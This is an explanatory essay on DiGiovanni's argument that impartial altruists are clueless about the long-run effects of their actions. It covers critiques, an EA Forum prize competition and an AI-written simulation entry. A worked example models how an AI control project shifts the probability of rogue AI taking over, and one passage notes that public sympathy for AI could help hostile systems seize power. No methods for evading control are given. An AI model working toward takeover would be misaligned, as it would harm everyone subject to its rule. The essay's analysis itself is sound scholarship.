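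The second premise is that she shouldn't represent an action's value by a single exact number, and shouldn't always force herself to make a best guess, even a vague one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of the outcome "misaligned AI takes over". This covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and another in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. Suppose the first is worth 0 and the second 10. If she gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the outcome is worth 2, and if she swaps the weights, it is worth 8. DiGiovanni thinks she has no evidence for choosing one pair of weights over the other, and that any figure she picks is arbitrary.

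DiGiovanni gives several reasons for the third premise, which is partly empirical. People can divide the future into only a limited number of categories, and each category still contains good and bad versions. They also notice considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they know may not be typical of the ones they have missed. And people who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly found considerations that made a promising plan look bad. For example, campaigning for the welfare of digital minds seems kind, but public sympathy for AI systems could help hostile ones take over. The computer tests in Robust Decision Making don't solve this, because planners can simulate only futures that somebody has thought of.

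### An AI safety project that might do harm

DiGiovanni gives an example from AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose the long-run future takes one of four forms: "rogue" AI systems end up in charge, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens, such as a war that prevents the other three. A control project shifts probability among the four. Its total effect is the sum of the changes in probability, each multiplied by the value of that future.

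In one set of estimates, the project lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of benevolent human rule by 1 point, of malevolent human rule by 0.1 and of "something else" by 0.9. The four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0, in the same order as above. The net effect is

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If benevolent human rule is worth only 0.2, perhaps because even kind people stop reflecting on their values too early, the result becomes −0.0122. With the other numbers fixed, the project does good only if benevolent human rule is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as rule by rogue AI. The threshold is this high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans.

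DiGiovanni gives two more pairs, in which benevolent human rule is clearly better than rogue AI.

| What differs between the two estimates | Net effect in the first | Net effect in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent human rule is worth 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The project lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The project raises the chance of benevolent rule by 0.2 points, or by only 0.04 with the rest going to "something else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

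The project could raise the chance of rogue AI if companies that adopt control methods become complacent and build dangerous systems sooner. In the third pair, the project lowers the chance of rogue AI by the same amount in both estimates, but in the second, most of that probability shifts to another bad outcome.

DiGiovanni says that he made up the numbers and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The example therefore shows how the sign can change, but not that the ranges should be this wide. A reader who finds it absurd that rogue AI might run the universe better than kind humans can reject the first pair, but the other two remain, so she would have to narrow several ranges at once to justify the project.

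### What the argument leaves in force

The conclusion applies only to impartial reasons and other equally far-reaching goals. DiGiovanni says that rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. The researcher therefore still has reason to tell the committee the truth and keep her promises to it.

People can also still have reason to prefer some actions when their goals are nearer. In DiGiovanni's view, they can trust their judgement when they understand what produces the result and have succeeded in similar cases. A hospital that wants fewer patients to die next year usually meets both conditions. A legislature that wants to protect its citizens from AI over the next twenty years meets them only partly, because it has plenty of experience with licences and accident reports but none with machines that outthink everyone.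 Its goal is still much narrower than the good of everyone who will ever live, so the researcher can accept DiGiovanni's argument and go on advising the committee about the next twenty years.

The argument also doesn't favour doing nothing. A person who can't compare the bill with the status quo has no impartial reason to prefer either one.

### Four replies, and a shortcut

One reply is that unknown effects cancel out. The philosopher William MacAskill says that an action's remote side effects may do great harm but may equally do more good than expected, so people can rely on the effects they can estimate. This is the right response to simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Even if they did balance today, the next discovery would upset the balance, and it is unclear in which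 direction.

Suppose a bag holds ten hidden considerations about someone's plan, and the first one she draws counts against it. If she knew that the bag held five good and five bad ones, the next is now more likely to be good, by five to four. If she had no idea of the mix and thought every mix equally likely, the next is now twice as likely to be bad as good. The same discovery should make her more hopeful in one case and less hopeful in the other, and nobody knows which case we are in. This example is a simple version of DiGiovanni's reply to a reader who suggested that people should just correct their estimates after each discovery. DiGiovanni said that the information points in several directions at once.

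Gregory Lewis argues that good forecasters beat chance on hard questions about world politics, so their best guesses about which actions do more good should also beat chance, since the challenges are similar. In his view, a guess with a 51% chance of being right is enough to act on if nothing else bears on the choice. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has checked a guess about an action's total good against the result. Such guesses might reliably follow something other than the truth, such as what the forecaster's friends find exciting. If a forecaster can say only that her guesses are right between 45% and 60% of the time, she doesn't know whether to follow them or do the opposite.

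This answer is strong for the far future but weaker for the next few years, because forecasters can at least check their short-term predictions, such as how many companies an AI system will hack.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that ordinary decisions have the same defect. People choose careers and marriages without an exact model or full awareness of the consequences, yet they aren't clueless about these choices. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, but that there is a principled threshold at which two actions become incomparable, which is when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. An early train gets the researcher to the committee's hearing sooner however she fills in the details, whereas in the control example, different details reverse the answer.

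The line is principled but difficult to apply. To decide that a choice lies beyond it, a researcher has to judge how much she is missing, and she can't inspect what she is missing. DiGiovanni relies on the history of unpleasant surprises. Ben West interprets that history differently in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. He writes that when a new argument about animals changed his mind, he already had the relevant facts but hadn't yet combined them. On this view, someone who is unaware is like a chess player who can't work out every line of play but still prefers some moves to others. The comparison is limited, because chess players learn from thousands of finished games which of their preferences to trust.

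Under bracketing, an approach Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed in 2025, people accept that they are clueless about the total consequences of their actions and decide based on the consequences they can assess. A donor may have no idea how bed nets will affect the world in a thousand years, but she knows that they save children now. She can set the other effects aside because they give her no clear reason either way. This doesn't depend on those effects cancelling out, so DiGiovanni's answer to MacAskill doesn't apply to it. Bracketing arguably favours causes with near-term benefits, which would be a big change for people who work on AI for the sake of the distant future.

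DiGiovanni doubts there is a non-arbitrary way to sort the effects. The donor could just as well treat one possible path to extinction as the effect she is clear about, and set aside everything else, including the children, as part of a total she can't judge. Then bracketing would count against the nets. Grouping the effects this way seems perverse, but a defender of bracketing needs a principle that rules it out.

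In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford examines the argument that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, which should decide when impartial reasons favor no action. That works when the other reasons favor one option. But a researcher choosing between two equally honest and compassionate projects loses nothing by assuming that DiGiovanni is wrong, though she shouldn't then tell her funder that she has impartial grounds for her choice.

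### The competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited people to refute the argument. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reported in August that people had submitted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has also written on bracketing.

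First prize went to Elliott Thornley (2026), for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Thornley imagines a claim X about which we know so little that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. There are three options:

- save 100 lives if X is true
- save 100 lives if X is false
- save one life for certain.

If X has a probability of 0.5%, the first gamble saves only half a life on average, which is worse than saving one for certain. If X has a probability of 99.5%, the same is true of the second gamble. So under DiGiovanni's first premise, nobody has grounds to prefer either gamble to saving one life for certain. But at every probability, at least one of the gambles is far better than saving one life. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save just the one, and that the first premise must therefore be false.

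In the other objection, Thornley grants all three premises. If someone tosses a fair coin and takes the first gamble on heads and the second on tails, they save 50 lives on average, whatever the probability of X. Even an ideal self would prefer that to saving one life. Some impartial preferences are therefore justified, and the conclusion doesn't follow. In the same way, a lottery between a halt and light rules was better than the weak licence full of exemptions. In general, if an option isn't best on any probability assignment in a person's set, some lottery among the other options is better on all of them.

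Thornley recommends choosing an action that is the single best on at least one assignment. To find actions that fail this test, he suggested comparing each with its neighbours. For example, he asked whether any amount of reflection could show that giving Make-A-Wish $5 is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. If not, Thornley argued, some lottery beats giving $5. A commenter pointed out that this comparison shows at most that $5 isn't better than its neighbours, while the proof requires it to be worse than some other action on every assignment. Thornley agreed that the neighbour test doesn't rule out actions. He returned to asking directly whether an action could be best, which is much harder to answer.

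Clifton called the argument neat but wasn't persuaded to act on it. An action can be best on one assignment and terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be an example, since on a different assignment it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton would rather follow ordinary morality than act on such thin support. He also dislikes preferring the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, the person holds one of the gambles and no longer prefers it to saving a life for certain.

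Thornley's rule is close to E-admissibility, so it rules out the weak licence for the researcher but doesn't settle the choice between the halt and light rules.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding objects that maximality lets a single probability assignment remove a preference that all the others support. He would instead treat preferability as a matter of degree. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected values and divides it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Suppose action A's expected value ranges from −10 to 50, and action B's from −20 to 20. The midpoints are 20 and 0 and the half-widths are 30 and 20, so A is preferable to B to degree 20/50, or 0.4. At 1 or above, the ranges no longer overlap.

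Mogensen wasn't sure how to understand such degrees, since whether to prefer A seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought that the edges of the ranges are too vague for anyone to calculate the measure, which depends only on those edges. If one new assignment lowers A's worst case from −10 to −60, the midpoint drops to −5, the half-width rises to 55, and the degree becomes −5/75, or about −0.07. A single outlier can therefore reverse the verdict, which is much the same weakness that Vinding finds in maximality.

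A writer called Impartial Partially, who won the other second prize, defends a version of bracketing that starts from individuals. A donor asks how her choice affects each person and ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear. If the choice is clearly better for somebody and clearly worse for nobody, she should make it. The rival version starts from groups and favors what is better for the largest group for which the overall answer is clear. Impartial Partially argues that altruistic reasons come from people, so a group's total shouldn't override a person with a clear complaint.

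This gives bracketing a principle for sorting effects, which DiGiovanni had said it lacked. He wrote that it moved him towards this version, but he remained pessimistic about using it. Donating for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which leaves the donor clueless about the balance again. Mogensen found the idea of "a person" problematic, since different choices bring different people into existence. If we invent a name for whoever would stand in a certain spot if the donor chose B, then choosing A is certain to be worse for the person with that name.

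The judges gave no outlier prize because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision isn't strong evidence for the argument, since one judge wrote the argument and another had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. But the judges named specific faults in their comments, and Thornley conceded one that a commenter had found. The competition did narrow the argument, because anyone who accepts the coin toss must give up the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified.

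### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap*, another entry, tested the argument on simulated agents. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of it, including the code, and a software engineer reproduced the results before submitting it. It wasn't among the ten essays the judges singled out.

In the first simulation, an agent can try any of ten projects or a safe option worth nothing. About half the projects do harm, and the agent doesn't know which. Each time it tries one, it gets a noisy report of the project's value. The essay compares four agents over 500 steps:

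- The precise agent starts with one set of probabilities, updates them, and favours projects that look good.
- The cautious agent has a range of probabilities and takes the safe option unless a project looks good across the whole range.
- The free agent has the same range but picks at random among all the options that no other option clearly beats.
- The random agent picks projects blindly.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 points on average and the free agent about 670, a difference too small to matter. The random agent ended near zero. The cautious agent earned exactly zero because its range was too wide to justify a first attempt, and without an attempt the range never narrowed. By step 100, the free agent had cut its eleven options to fewer than two on average.

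In the second simulation, the agent makes one choice between two actions with opposite values and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 point a step, with entering an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new field is worth 2 points a step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 points on entry, learns its mistake and goes home. Over T steps, it gains about T points if the field is good and loses about 51 if it isn't, so exploring is better when p is above roughly

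51 / (T + 51).

That threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. If the agent knows only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9, exploring is better for every value in that range when 500 steps remain. The essay concludes that an agent who can't compare single acts may still be able to compare long-run policies, and can prefer "explore, then adapt" to "stay at home" without knowing an exact probability.

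DiGiovanni raised three objections. He had never recommended inaction, so the cautious agent doesn't represent his view. The third simulation needs the agent to learn about all the considerations that could reverse the verdict, which is much harder than learning about some new ones. Nobody knows T, the time available. The formula supports this last objection, because at p = 0.15 exploring wins only if T is above about 290, or above about 2,800 if the harm on entry is 500 instead of 50. An agent who can't put limits on the harm or the time available is clueless again.

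No simulation can show how clueless people are, because the programmer decides what the agents can find out. In the first simulation, agents get noisy but unbiased reports of a project's whole value, and nobody gets such reports about the total effects of an AI law. The simulations do show how a decision rule behaves once someone has specified the feedback. The cautious agent's failure is a good reason not to treat "I can't compare these" as "I should do nothing". It supports small experiments that the researcher can undo, such as a trial of accident reporting, but not publishing a model's weights, which she can't undo, because every agent in the third simulation can go home after a bad first step.

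### Would it help to hold only one framework?

The same argument applies to someone who holds a single framework, so a critic can't use it against pluralism in particular. DiGiovanni notes that it works even for a person with exact probabilities for the broad possibilities, because they can still be vague about what happens within each one. All six estimates in the control example fit within the rapid self-improvement framework. A colleague who is certain of that framework still has to judge how well benevolent humans would run the future, and whether control research makes companies complacent. Someone certain of slow diffusion has to judge what decades of ordinary AI will do to wars, populations and animals over the next thousand years.

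Holding a second framework can cause a milder form of this problem. When the only options were the halt and light rules, the researcher had no recommendation, while a colleague committed to either framework had one. A third option or better evidence could give her one, because the scores in her table cover a limited period and a few effects. If the scores had to cover everything that will ever happen, her colleague's 80 for the halt would be as arbitrary as any score she could give.

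She may even be slightly better off for having read widely. Neither of her first two frameworks covers gradual disempowerment, so she would have missed that danger if she had settled on one of them early. DiGiovanni could reply that such a surprise is a sign of more to come, but her colleague has at least as many surprises ahead and has had less practice looking for them.
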